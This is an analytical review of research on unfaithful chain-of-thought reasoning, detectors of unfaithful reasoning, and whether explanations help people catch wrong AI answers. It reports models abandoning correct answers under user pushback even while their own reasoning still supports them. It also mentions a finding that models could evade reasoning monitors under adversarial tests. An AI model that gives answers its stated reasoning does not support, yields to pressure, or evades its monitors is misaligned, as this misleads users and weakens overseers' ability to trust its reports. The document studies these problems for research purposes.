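In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues. They collected chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful and discussed their disagreements. They looked for two broad problems: steps that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, and steps that did not connect to the question or the answer. The most common specific sign was a skipped step.

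| | Faithful reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

About 23% of the right answers came with unfaithful reasoning, compared with 52% of the wrong ones. But more accurate models did not always reason more faithfully. On the mathematics questions, Qwen 2.5 answered 88.6% correctly and Llama 3.1 75.3%, but Qwen's reasoning was unfaithful slightly more often (26.0% against 22.0%).

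Models gave unfaithful reasoning more often on hard questions, typically skipping steps or contradicting themselves. On the logic questions, the rate was 18.18% for easy ones and 38.25% for hard ones. Shen and colleagues also report a rise for very easy questions, where they think models tend to justify an obvious answer after the fact.

The change under distribution shift was much larger. On the biology questions, the rate rose from 20.22% in-distribution to 73.91% out-of-distribution. Shen and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they divided the questions, so it is hard to know what kind of shift caused the rise. The sample may also be small, since 17 cases out of 23 would give 73.91%.

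More seriously, the experts could not observe how the models reached their answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on visible signs in the text instead. But as Jacovi and Goldberg warned about human ratings, such labels partly measure plausibility. A weak model that accurately reports its muddled reasoning may skip steps and contradict itself, and so look unfaithful, while Haiku's inaccurate account of its addition would look faithful. The results are therefore good evidence that reasoning gets worse on hard and unfamiliar questions, but weaker evidence that it becomes less faithful.

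The same limitation affects the benchmark's comparison of 11 automatic methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning. Shen and colleagues measured F1, which balances the share of unfaithful cases a method catches against the share of the cases it flags that are unfaithful. An LLM that read the whole chain of thought usually did best, with scores of up to 79.2. This is unsurprising, because the LLM and the human experts looked for the same signs in the same text.

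Other methods changed the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed too. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, it may not have been using that reasoning. Inserting mistakes worked fairly well on mathematics, with an F1 of 66.7 for Llama 3.1, since each step usually depends on the one before. It was less reliable on factual and biology questions, where a model can often ignore one faulty sentence. No method was best in every case. For Gemini on biology, removing steps scored 66.7, while the LLM reader scored only 42.5.

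### Nine rounds of pushback

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, tested whether models give up a right answer when users object without offering any evidence or even a hint about the answer. In the first of nine rounds, a program asks a question with a known answer. In each of the next eight, it objects and repeats the question, and the model sees the whole conversation so far.

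The objections come in random order. Two express doubt, such as "Are you sure?", and two name a wrong answer. In the others, the user says they feel misled, says most people disagree, calls the response stupid, or claims to be an expert who knows the model is wrong.

In every round, Li and colleagues recorded whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning reached the right answer. For the second check, an LLM judge read only the reasoning, not the question or the answer key, so it had to report which option the reasoning settled on.

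In one conversation, the question was where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and the right option was C. After a single "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B went through the options again and concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but then told the user it was D. Li and colleagues call right reasoning followed by a wrong answer "unfaithful capitulation".

For questions that the model initially answered correctly, the main measure is how often the reasoning was still right at the "first flip", the first round in which the answer became wrong. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3-32B, because users can switch on or off its thinking, a separate block of reasoning before the reply.

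| Questions | Thinking | Flip rate | Share of first flips with right reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency (general knowledge, four options) | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, up to ten options) | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| MT-Consistency without the options | On | 25.4% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | On | 4.3% | 32.0% |

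With thinking on, the reasoning was still right in about half of the first flips on three of the four question sets. Li and colleagues suggest the share was lower in mathematics because the last step of the reasoning is itself the answer, which makes a mismatch less likely. The mathematics result is based on only 25 flips.

Judging errors don't seem to explain the mismatches between reasoning and answer. GPT-4o read the reasoning in 100 of the mismatches and picked the same option as the original judge in 86. It found no clear conclusion in 13 and picked a different option in one. It never found the conclusion unclear when both the reasoning and the answer were right, so the reasoning in some mismatches may already have been inconclusive.

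GPT-OSS-20B also writes its reasoning in a separate channel, and that reasoning was still right in 9 of its 17 first flips on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 31B ran with its built-in thinking disabled and reasoned within the reply, and its reasoning was still right in only 2 of 9 first flips. These results fit the view that mismatches arise mainly when a model writes its reasoning separately, but there are too few flips to confirm it.

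### Does thinking cause the mismatch?

Li and colleagues go further and claim that reasoning creates the gap between what the model concludes and what it answers. They base this on a comparison of the same model on the same questions with thinking on and off. The share of mismatches among first flips was about four times as high with thinking on. But that share can also rise without more mismatches, if there are fewer flips of other kinds.

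The published figures let us separate the two. On MT-Consistency, there were 67 first flips with thinking on and 179 with it off. The flip rates were 12.0% and 30.1%, which implies totals of about 558 and 595 questions, presumably those the model had answered correctly at the start. The table restates the results as shares of those totals.

| MT-Consistency, Qwen3-32B | Thinking on | Thinking off |
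|---|---|---|
| Questions (calculated) | about 558 | about 595 |
| First flips | 67 (12.0%) | 179 (30.1%) |
| Right reasoning, wrong answer | 34 (6.1%) | 23 (3.9%) |
| Wrong or unclear reasoning, wrong answer | 33 (5.9%) | 156 (26.2%) |

Mismatches occurred on about 6% of questions with thinking on and 4% with it off, a difference that could be due to chance ($p \approx 0.08$ in a simple test that treats the two sets of questions as separate samples). The other flips, in which the reasoning gave way too, fell from 26% with thinking off to 6% with it on. Mismatches therefore make up a larger share of flips mostly because thinking prevented flips of this other kind.

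The pattern is the same on MMLU-Pro, where turning thinking on raised mismatches from about 5% of questions to 9% and reduced other flips from 32% to 9%. However, the MMLU-Pro counts imply only about 225 questions out of the 700 in the experiment, and Li and colleagues do not explain why.

The comparison is also less closely matched than it seems, because thinking affected which of the questions the model flipped on, so the first flips differed between the two settings. A closer match would use only the questions on which the model flipped in both. It's also unclear what the judge read with thinking off, when there was no separate block of reasoning. If it read the reply itself, the conclusion and the answer could hardly differ because they were part of the same text, and the low share would partly be a result of the method.

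Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on five sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with a fixed order of objections. The share of mismatches was 14 to 67 points higher with thinking on at every size. This makes it unlikely that the finding is a fluke, but the measure is still a share of flips, so it has the same ambiguity.

The evidence indicates that thinking made Qwen3-32B much less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. In about half of the cases where it did abandon one, its reasoning still supported the correct answer. Whether thinking also causes additional mismatches between reasoning and answer remains open. Answers are more reliable with thinking on, but the final answer may not match even sound reasoning.

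### Between the reasoning and the answer

To find out where the answer changes, Li and colleagues examined 80 cases in which Qwen3-32B's reasoning was right but its final answer was wrong. They measured the probability of each option's letter immediately after the reasoning ended. The right letter was the most probable in 83.8% of cases. The result was similar with four different lead-ins to the answer, including one the model generated itself.

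They suspect that the user's suggestion influences the reply late, because the mismatches were concentrated in rounds where the user named a wrong answer. But the same measurement also covered 197 opposite cases, in which the reasoning was wrong and the final answer was right. The right letter was the most probable one in only 1.5% of those. So in both groups the probabilities agreed with the reasoning at that point, and the final answer departed from it later. Pressure towards a wrong answer can't explain why the final answer sometimes changed from wrong to right.

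Li and colleagues tried regenerating the answer to match the reasoning whenever the two disagreed, but this did more harm than good. On MT-Consistency, it corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and turned 56% from right to wrong, which lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19% and turned 35% from right to wrong.

Their explanation is that the reasoning also discusses the wrong option the user suggested, which may then become the new answer. Cases where the reasoning was wrong but the answer was right may also have contributed, since the remedy doesn't identify which of the two is right. A disagreement between them is therefore a useful sign of an error, but not a reason to believe the reasoning over the answer.

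### Do detectors of unfaithful reasoning survive a shift?

Nobody can check every chain of thought by hand, so developers use other programs to monitor them. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding was based largely on tests that instructed the model to evade them. But a monitor can also fail when the model isn't trying to evade it, because the reasoning looks different from the examples the monitor's developers used.

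*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested whether detectors of unfaithful reasoning give the same verdict when someone rewords or translates a chain of thought without affecting its faithfulness, and a different one when its faithfulness changes. The researchers produced ten versions of each of 750 questions with each of two models, which gave nearly 15,000 chains of thought. They created some unfaithful examples by planting a decisive cue that the reasoning did not mention, so these labels did not depend on how convincing the text looked.

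The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen faithful example above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector uses | Familiar data | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the reasoning mentions the cue | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| How the answer responds to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
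| The model's final internal state | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| A mix of behavioural and internal features | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| The stability of the model's attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Changes in internal states during the reasoning (SIFT) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The detector that used edited reasoning was the best on familiar data but among the worst everywhere else. The detectors lost between 0.17 and 0.29 on a new language, but the attention-based detector lost only 0.05 on a new subject. This contradicts Mohammad and colleagues' conclusion that all existing detectors lose at least 0.15 under shift. The language test covered only English and Turkish, so the largest losses may not be typical of other languages.

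Rewording alone changed the verdicts of the five existing detectors in 29% to 36% of cases, while reordering the steps changed them in only 6% to 9%. As with the top word in an attribution, a verdict can change easily when the score is close to the threshold. A detector may rank most cases correctly and still have many scores near the threshold, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee stable verdicts.

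Shift caused most of this instability in five of the preprint's six detectors. This contradicts the preprint's headline finding that over 80% of the instability comes from random seeds, meaning that detectors trained with different starting values disagree even on unchanged text. Seeds accounted for 82% of the changed verdicts for the attention-based detector, but only 27% for SIFT and exactly 30% for each of the other four. Four identical percentages would be surprising in real measurements, so the breakdown needs checking before anyone relies on it.

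Two other details in the preprint are reasons for caution. The main results give SIFT's gap under shift as 0.10, but a more detailed comparison gives its average loss on new models as 0.18. The method also requires access to a model's internal states, yet the preprint reports results for GPT-4o and Claude 3, whose internal states outside researchers cannot access.

Some limits do not depend on these measurements. Mohammad and colleagues prove that a detector cannot distinguish two models if it sees only how they respond to a set of interventions and they respond identically to all of them. In symbols, if $R(M)$ is a model's responses and $g$ turns them into a score, then

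$$R(M_1) = R(M_2) \quad \Rightarrow \quad g(R(M_1)) = g(R(M_2))$$

even if only one model uses its written reasoning. The proof is short, but it has a practical consequence: passing more examples through the same hint or editing test won't reveal a difference that the test can't detect. Researchers need a new kind of intervention or evidence from inside the model.

To avoid unreliable verdicts, SIFT abstains when a chain of thought looks too unlike its training examples. At its chosen setting, it abstained on 51% of chains of thought. If it had to judge every case, about 32% of its verdicts would be wrong. The error rate was about 20% when it judged only the 45% of cases most similar to its training examples, and 6% when it judged only the most similar quarter.

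Averaging the scores of four copies of an ordinary detector, trained with different seeds, is simpler than SIFT and did almost as well. Its overall score, which combines stability, sensitivity and the share of cases judged, was within 0.01 of SIFT's. When an averaged detector and SIFT each judged 70% of the cases, the difference between them was not statistically significant ($p = 0.21$). Averaging is therefore an easier first step for anyone who runs such a detector, but a person would still have to review the cases on which it abstains.

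## Do explanations help people notice wrong answers?

When an automatic monitor abstains, a person has to judge the answer, and most people who use a language model have no monitor. They usually get an explanation with the answer. Even an unfaithful explanation, like the shaded punctuation marks that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, might help them reject wrong answers. It might also make wrong answers more convincing.

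### How to score reliance

In the standard experiment, people answer questions with help from a system that is sometimes wrong. Some see only the system's answer and others also see an explanation, or each person sees some answers of both kinds. The researchers know which answers are right, so they can calculate two rates:

$$r = \Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{answer is right}) \qquad w = \Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{answer is wrong})$$

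The rate $w$ at which people accept wrong answers measures overreliance. An explanation that only makes people more suspicious lowers both $w$ and the rate $r$ at which they accept right answers, and one that only makes them more willing to accept answers raises both. An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it widens the gap $r - w$.

The accuracy of people's final answers can hide this. If the system is right on a share $a$ of the questions, and every question has two possible answers, that accuracy is

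$$A = ar + (1-a)(1-w)$$

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and people accept 70% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Their accuracy in judging the answers is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. If an explanation makes them accept 90% of all answers, their accuracy rises to 0.74, even though they are no better at spotting errors and now accept more of them. Some researchers therefore use a system that is right exactly half the time. Accuracy is then $A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(r-w)$, where $r$ and $w$ are the proportions of right and wrong answers that people accept, so accepting more of both equally doesn't raise it. However, people may treat such an unreliable system differently from the ones they normally use.

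A trust rating would probably rise in this example too. On its own it has the same weakness, because a single rating of the whole system can't show whether people trusted it only when its answers were right.

Some experiments also include a group that answers without any help, which shows how often people would have reached the system's answer by themselves.

### Arguments for right and wrong answers

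In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An invented assistant called Theta answered every question, adding an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Each person saw every combination twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers registered their design and analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

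They generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. The table shows how often people accepted Theta's answer and their overall accuracy, which is calculated from the two rates.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
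| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants accepted wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues chose hard questions. Fewer than half of a pilot group had answered each one correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

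Without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points, multiplying the odds of acceptance by about 1.8 (a regression coefficient of 0.60, $p = 0.002$). It raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points, which could be due to chance ($p \approx 0.15$ in a simple test that treats the answers as separate samples), although the full statistical model found no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that explanations failed to help people reject wrong answers than that they made people much more likely to accept them. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 points, so this failure would not be visible from overall accuracy alone.

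People's ratings were even less informative. They rated how well Theta justified its answer on a seven-point scale, and explanations raised the average from 2.58 to 5.52 when the answer was right and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong. In both cases, people also became more confident in their own final answers and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Sources had a more selective effect. When shown without an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0 points, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant ($p = 0.002$). Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, reversing most of the 10-point drop.

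Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open them, and 19.5% if they had none. Careful people may be more likely both to open a source and to answer correctly, so reading the sources may not account for the whole difference. The sources were also real and relevant, which a chatbot's links sometimes aren't.

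Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one ($p = 0.002$). The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Although simple arithmetic was enough to find the contradictions, people accepted these answers about as often as wrong answers without any explanation (73.2%).

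Kim and colleagues had also watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of their tasks, and in 9 of those the person ended up agreeing with the wrong answer. Nine of the 16 people thought its explanations described, at least in part, how it had reached the answer. Their reason was often that the explanations came in steps or cited a source, though neither feature makes an explanation faithful.

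### Explanations or the passages behind them

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search program as aids for checking claims. The claims came from a game in which players try to write statements that fool one another. The study had five groups of 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims as true or false.

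People judged claims correctly 59% of the time with only the claim, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. They took 1.0 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.5 with the passages, so the explanation looks like the better tool on these averages. The table splits people's accuracy by whether ChatGPT had judged the claim correctly, which it did for 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
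|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Retrieved passages | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Passages and explanation | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 0.73 | 0.56 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Those who read the explanation accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts. The other group gave the same wrong answer 51% of the time without seeing ChatGPT's verdict, so about 14 points of the 65% come from ChatGPT's influence.

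No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of being told an answer. The experiment with Theta separated the two and found a smaller effect on wrong answers.

Which tool gives better results depends on how often the model is right. If people's accuracy in each column of the table stays the same, the explanation and the passages are equally good when

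$$0.87a + 0.35(1-a) = 0.79a + 0.54(1-a)$$

which gives $a \approx 0.70$. Below that, readers do better with the passages. ChatGPT was above it with the passages in its prompt, but was right on only 59.5% of the claims without them. The threshold is rough, because each group was so small. A more accurate model would clear it easily, but its readers might still accept most of the wrong answers that remain.

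Giving people both the passages and the explanation was not significantly better than giving them either one alone, and it took the longest, at 2.7 minutes per claim. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but also made them less accurate when ChatGPT's single explanation would have been right.

Si and colleagues also asked people to describe how they had decided. When people who saw only an explanation rejected a wrong one, their most common reason, in 40.7% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, but then gave details that confirmed it. Others accepted wrong explanations because they knew nothing about the subject, or because quotations from the passages made the explanation look convincing. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

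### Evidence that readers can check

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested a system that answers questions by picking a few words from a Wikipedia article. Its explanation was the sentence or short paragraph around those words. Some people heard the answers, as they would from a voice assistant, and others read them on a screen.

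Each person in seven groups of 75 accepted or rejected a system's answers to 40 questions. The system was right on half of them. Accepting a right answer earned 15 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 15 cents, and rejecting an answer earned nothing. Jacovi and Miller's account of trust requires that people have something to lose, and here they had a small amount of money at stake. The table shows how often they made the right choice.

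| What came with the answer | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | not tested |
| The system's confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| Confidence and one sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a paragraph | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Confidence and a sentence-long summary | 71.3% | not tested |

People who heard a one-sentence explanation accepted more right answers than people who heard only the system's confidence, and they accepted fewer wrong ones (34% instead of 40%). On a screen, people accepted 32% of wrong answers with a one-sentence explanation and 30% with a paragraph. The lower rates on a screen may partly come from reading instead of listening, since nobody saw the system's confidence alone on a screen.

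The same paragraph worked much worse aloud than on a screen. It took 30 to 40 seconds to hear, and a listener can't skip back to check a detail. Only 30% of listeners thought its length was right, compared with more than 85% of readers. The summary was as short as the single sentence but contained more information, and listeners did worse with it. An explanation that works in a chat window may therefore fail in a voice assistant.

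These explanations reduced overreliance and Theta's did not, most likely because these were extracts from an article, which may or may not support the answer, whereas ChatGPT had written Theta's explanations to justify the answer. In that respect the extracts are closer to Theta's sources. The selection of questions also helped, because González and colleagues removed cases where the answer was right but the extract did not support it. This made an irrelevant extract a better sign of a wrong answer than it would be in ordinary use.

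Even so, people accepted nearly a third of the wrong answers. Many of these mistakes occurred on the same 30% of the questions. In most of them, the extract made the answer seem plausible without confirming it. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and cited a sentence saying he was a Portuguese priest and friar. People who didn't know the right answer, Saint William of Perth, often accepted this one. In other cases, the extract shared words with the question. One extract mentioned 30 baseball teams across two leagues, with 15 in each, and many people accepted "30" as the number in one league.

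### How people come to overrule a system

These results show how often people reject wrong answers, but show less about how they decide. For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked with a classifier, then interviewed them. Half used a person's details to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others read an online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

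Every participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with the classifier's prediction and an explanation. For half of the cases, the explanation was an attribution from LIME, shown as highlighted words in the biographies. For the other half, it was a pair of similar cases from the training data, with the classifier's prediction and the correct label for each.

People overruled the classifier for three reasons. Some were already sure of the answer. One participant knew that certain truck drivers earn well and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Some disagreed with the cues in the explanation. When the explanation highlighted "university" in a biography but not "adjunct", one participant took this as a sign that the person was not a professor. Others saw evidence that the classifier was unreliable, most clearly when it had been wrong about both similar cases.

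The first two ways depend on knowing something about the subject. People with weak intuitions looked harder at the explanation, but if they found nothing wrong with it, they tended to accept the prediction. This may help explain why so many people accepted wrong answers about water in the lungs or the patron saint of adoptive parents, subjects most of them knew little about.

Highlighting words sometimes led people away from answers they had got right on their own. In biography cases where the classifier was wrong but the person had initially been right, the person's final answer was right in only 7 of 17 cases when the explanation highlighted words, compared with 15 of 20 when it showed similar cases. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the text.

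Participants made the ten wrong decisions for different reasons. In three cases they admitted having a weak intuition, and in another three they found the highlighting convincing. In the other four, they disagreed with the highlighting, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the prediction anyway. People therefore sometimes accept an answer even when they find fault with its explanation.

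These numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Most participants also had considerable experience with machine learning, so the general public may overrule a system less often, or for different reasons.

### Do readers notice errors in a chain of thought?

Park and colleagues asked readers about the reasoning itself. They showed each of 800 American crowd workers one moral situation, made up of a picture and a short description, with a chain of thought and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4V, a model that handles both images and text, wrote the original reasoning. After checking that it was clean, the researchers left some chains alone and planted one error in each of the others:

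- an omission removed a step that the verdict depended on;
- a contradiction reversed a step, so that it conflicted with the rest of the reasoning;
- a hallucination added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

Half of the verdicts differed from the situation's label in the source dataset. The researchers also varied the tone by adding words like "might" and "possibly", or "definitely" and "clearly". Participants first reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system to make similar judgments.

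| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers reported contradictions and hallucinations more than four times as often as they reported errors in clean reasoning, and they trusted the system less when those errors were present. Omissions were much harder to spot and barely affected agreement.

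Trust nevertheless followed the verdict closely, with a correlation of 0.82 between trust and agreement. The next table separates verdicts that matched the dataset's label from those that did not.

| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | Clean | 4% | 4.45 |
| Matches the label | Hallucination | 51% | 3.02 |
| Contradicts the label | Clean | 27% | 1.97 |
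| Contradicts the label | Hallucination | 78% | 1.43 |

A hallucination lowered trust by 1.43 points when the verdict matched the label. Changing the verdict lowered trust in clean reasoning by 2.48 points. So readers trusted the system more when it used invented details to reach the expected verdict than when it argued cleanly for the opposite one.

This is partly sensible, though Park and colleagues see it as a failure to scrutinise the reasoning. The trust question was about similar judgments in future, and a verdict the reader believes is wrong is good evidence about those. An argument for a wrong verdict also probably has a weak point even without a planted error, so some of the 27% who reported an error in clean reasoning may have been right.

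Readers who missed a planted error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, almost the same as for clean reasoning. Those who reported one gave 3.30 and 1.99. This fits the idea that noticing an error lowers trust, but readers who dislike a verdict may instead look harder for faults. Omissions were the errors readers most often missed while giving a high rating. This happened in 27.5% of cases in the main results and 35% to 42% in the appendix, and the paper does not explain the difference. The rate was much lower for contradictions and hallucinations in both places.

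A confident tone made readers less likely to report an error. They reported one in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These rates seem to include reasoning without errors, because the average for the three planted errors alone would be about 58%. Part of the decline may therefore be fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for omissions, so confident wording probably did make readers miss some real errors. The test assigned the wording at random, and explanations written to persuade could have a stronger effect.

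The experiment may also overstate how carefully people normally read. Every participant had to say whether there was an error before giving the two ratings, which could have made them read more closely. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone would act on the system's judgment, and mistakes had no consequences for the participants.

### From pictures to text

The results will probably carry over to text-only tasks better for some errors than for others. Park and colleagues did not test such a task but suggest doing so next.

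The result for contradictions should transfer best, because readers can find them from the reasoning alone. In the experiments with Theta and with fact-checking, which were text-only, people used contradictions to reject wrong answers. However, people find it easier to spot a contradiction when asked to look for errors than to reject an answer because of one, as Theta's claim about Brazil showed.

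The 66.3% for hallucinations probably depends on readers having the picture, since they could look at it and see that a detail was missing. In a text-only task they could do the same with the source document, but someone who asks a chatbot a factual question often has nothing to compare the answer with.

Omissions are likely to be a problem in text too, because nothing on the page shows what is missing. They were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those models caught only 30% to 68% of the planted omissions when asked the same general question as the human readers. An unmentioned hint may be even harder to notice than a missing step, which leaves a gap in the argument that a careful reader can find. Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint's influence can still look complete.

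The close link between trust and agreement is the hardest result to extend to factual questions. Most people have an opinion about whether an action is wrong, so they could compare the model's verdict with their own. When people don't know the answer to a factual question, they have no opinion to compare it with and may go by how good the explanation seems. With Theta, this wouldn't have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, because people rated the explanations for both almost exactly the same.

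## Do people adjust their reliance when inputs are unfamiliar?

People who can't judge an answer themselves may fall back on what they know about the system, such as its advertised accuracy, which usually comes from tests on data similar to its training data. If a classifier is 84% accurate in those tests but 77% accurate on a customer's documents, the customer can't discover the drop without labelling some of the documents and checking. A screen that shows only a label and some highlighted words doesn't show when a document is unlike the training data.

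*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports experiments in which people's trust depended on both the model's stated accuracy on held-out data and the accuracy they saw in practice. But many users never learn which answers were right, so they have only the stated figure, which may not apply to the case in front of them.

### People and a classifier on unfamiliar cases

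Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people on familiar and unfamiliar cases in three tasks. In the text task, participants read a short online biography and guessed whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The other two tasks used tables of seven facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal record. In the ICPSR task, participants predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in the COMPAS task, whether the defendant would reoffend within two years.

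For each task, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier only on defendants aged at least 25 (26 in COMPAS) or on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were out-of-domain. The researchers chose these cut-offs to make the classifier's accuracy fall as much as possible, so the falls below don't indicate how much accuracy would fall under a typical shift.

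The table compares the classifier with participants who had no help from it. On the defendants, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Task | Cases | People alone | Classifier alone | Classifier's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | 7.5 |
| ICPSR | Unfamiliar | 55.9% | 55.0% | −0.9 |
| COMPAS | Familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | 5.5 |
| COMPAS | Unfamiliar | 54.5% | 56.1% | 1.6 |
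| Biographies | Familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | 20.6 |
| Biographies | Unfamiliar | 68.4% | 76.6% | 8.2 |

People did worse on younger defendants, but the classifier's performance fell more. People did better on short biographies than on long ones. The classifier's lead over people shrank in all three tasks, so its advice was less useful on unfamiliar cases.

Each task had 1,296 crowd workers, split evenly between six conditions, and each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help, and the others first practised on five or six examples with explanations. Two of these groups then judged the cases alone, while the other three saw the classifier's prediction and an explanation for every case.

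On familiar cases, people in every condition were less accurate than the classifier alone. On younger defendants, they did about as well as the classifier, mainly because its accuracy had fallen so much. On short biographies, they were still less accurate than the classifier. Seeing the predictions generally made people more accurate on both long and short biographies, but did not significantly change their accuracy on defendants.

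### Agreement without advice

Liu and colleagues measured how often participants' answers matched the classifier's. In ICPSR, participants agreed with the classifier about 10 percentage points less often for younger defendants than for older ones, and their agreement with its wrong predictions also fell in every condition. The researchers suggest that people seemed to recognise that the classifier was more likely to be wrong.

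However, matches with wrong predictions also became rarer in the group that had no help. Those people never saw a prediction, so they can't have adjusted their reliance on it. They may have used many of the same cues as the classifier, in a way that led to the same answer more often for older defendants.

Matches can be very common without any reliance. On older defendants in ICPSR, people matched right and wrong predictions about equally often. If the unaided group matched a share $g$ of both, its accuracy and the classifier's satisfy

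$$0.609 = 0.684\,g + 0.316\,(1-g)$$

which gives $g \approx 0.80$. People who saw none of the predictions would have agreed with about four in five of them.

Reliance is how much seeing the advice raises agreement above this baseline. On unfamiliar cases in both ICPSR and the biography task, people who saw the predictions agreed with significantly more of the wrong ones than people who had no help. So they still relied on the classifier outside its domain, and made some of its errors as a result. The published tests don't establish whether the advice influenced them less on these cases than on familiar ones.

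In the COMPAS results, people may not have adjusted their reliance when inputs were unfamiliar. Agreement with the classifier was significantly lower for younger defendants in all three groups that judged the cases without predictions, but in only one of the three groups that saw predictions. Seeing the predictions may have kept people's answers close to the classifier's when they would otherwise have diverged. This evidence is weak, since a significant result in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ.

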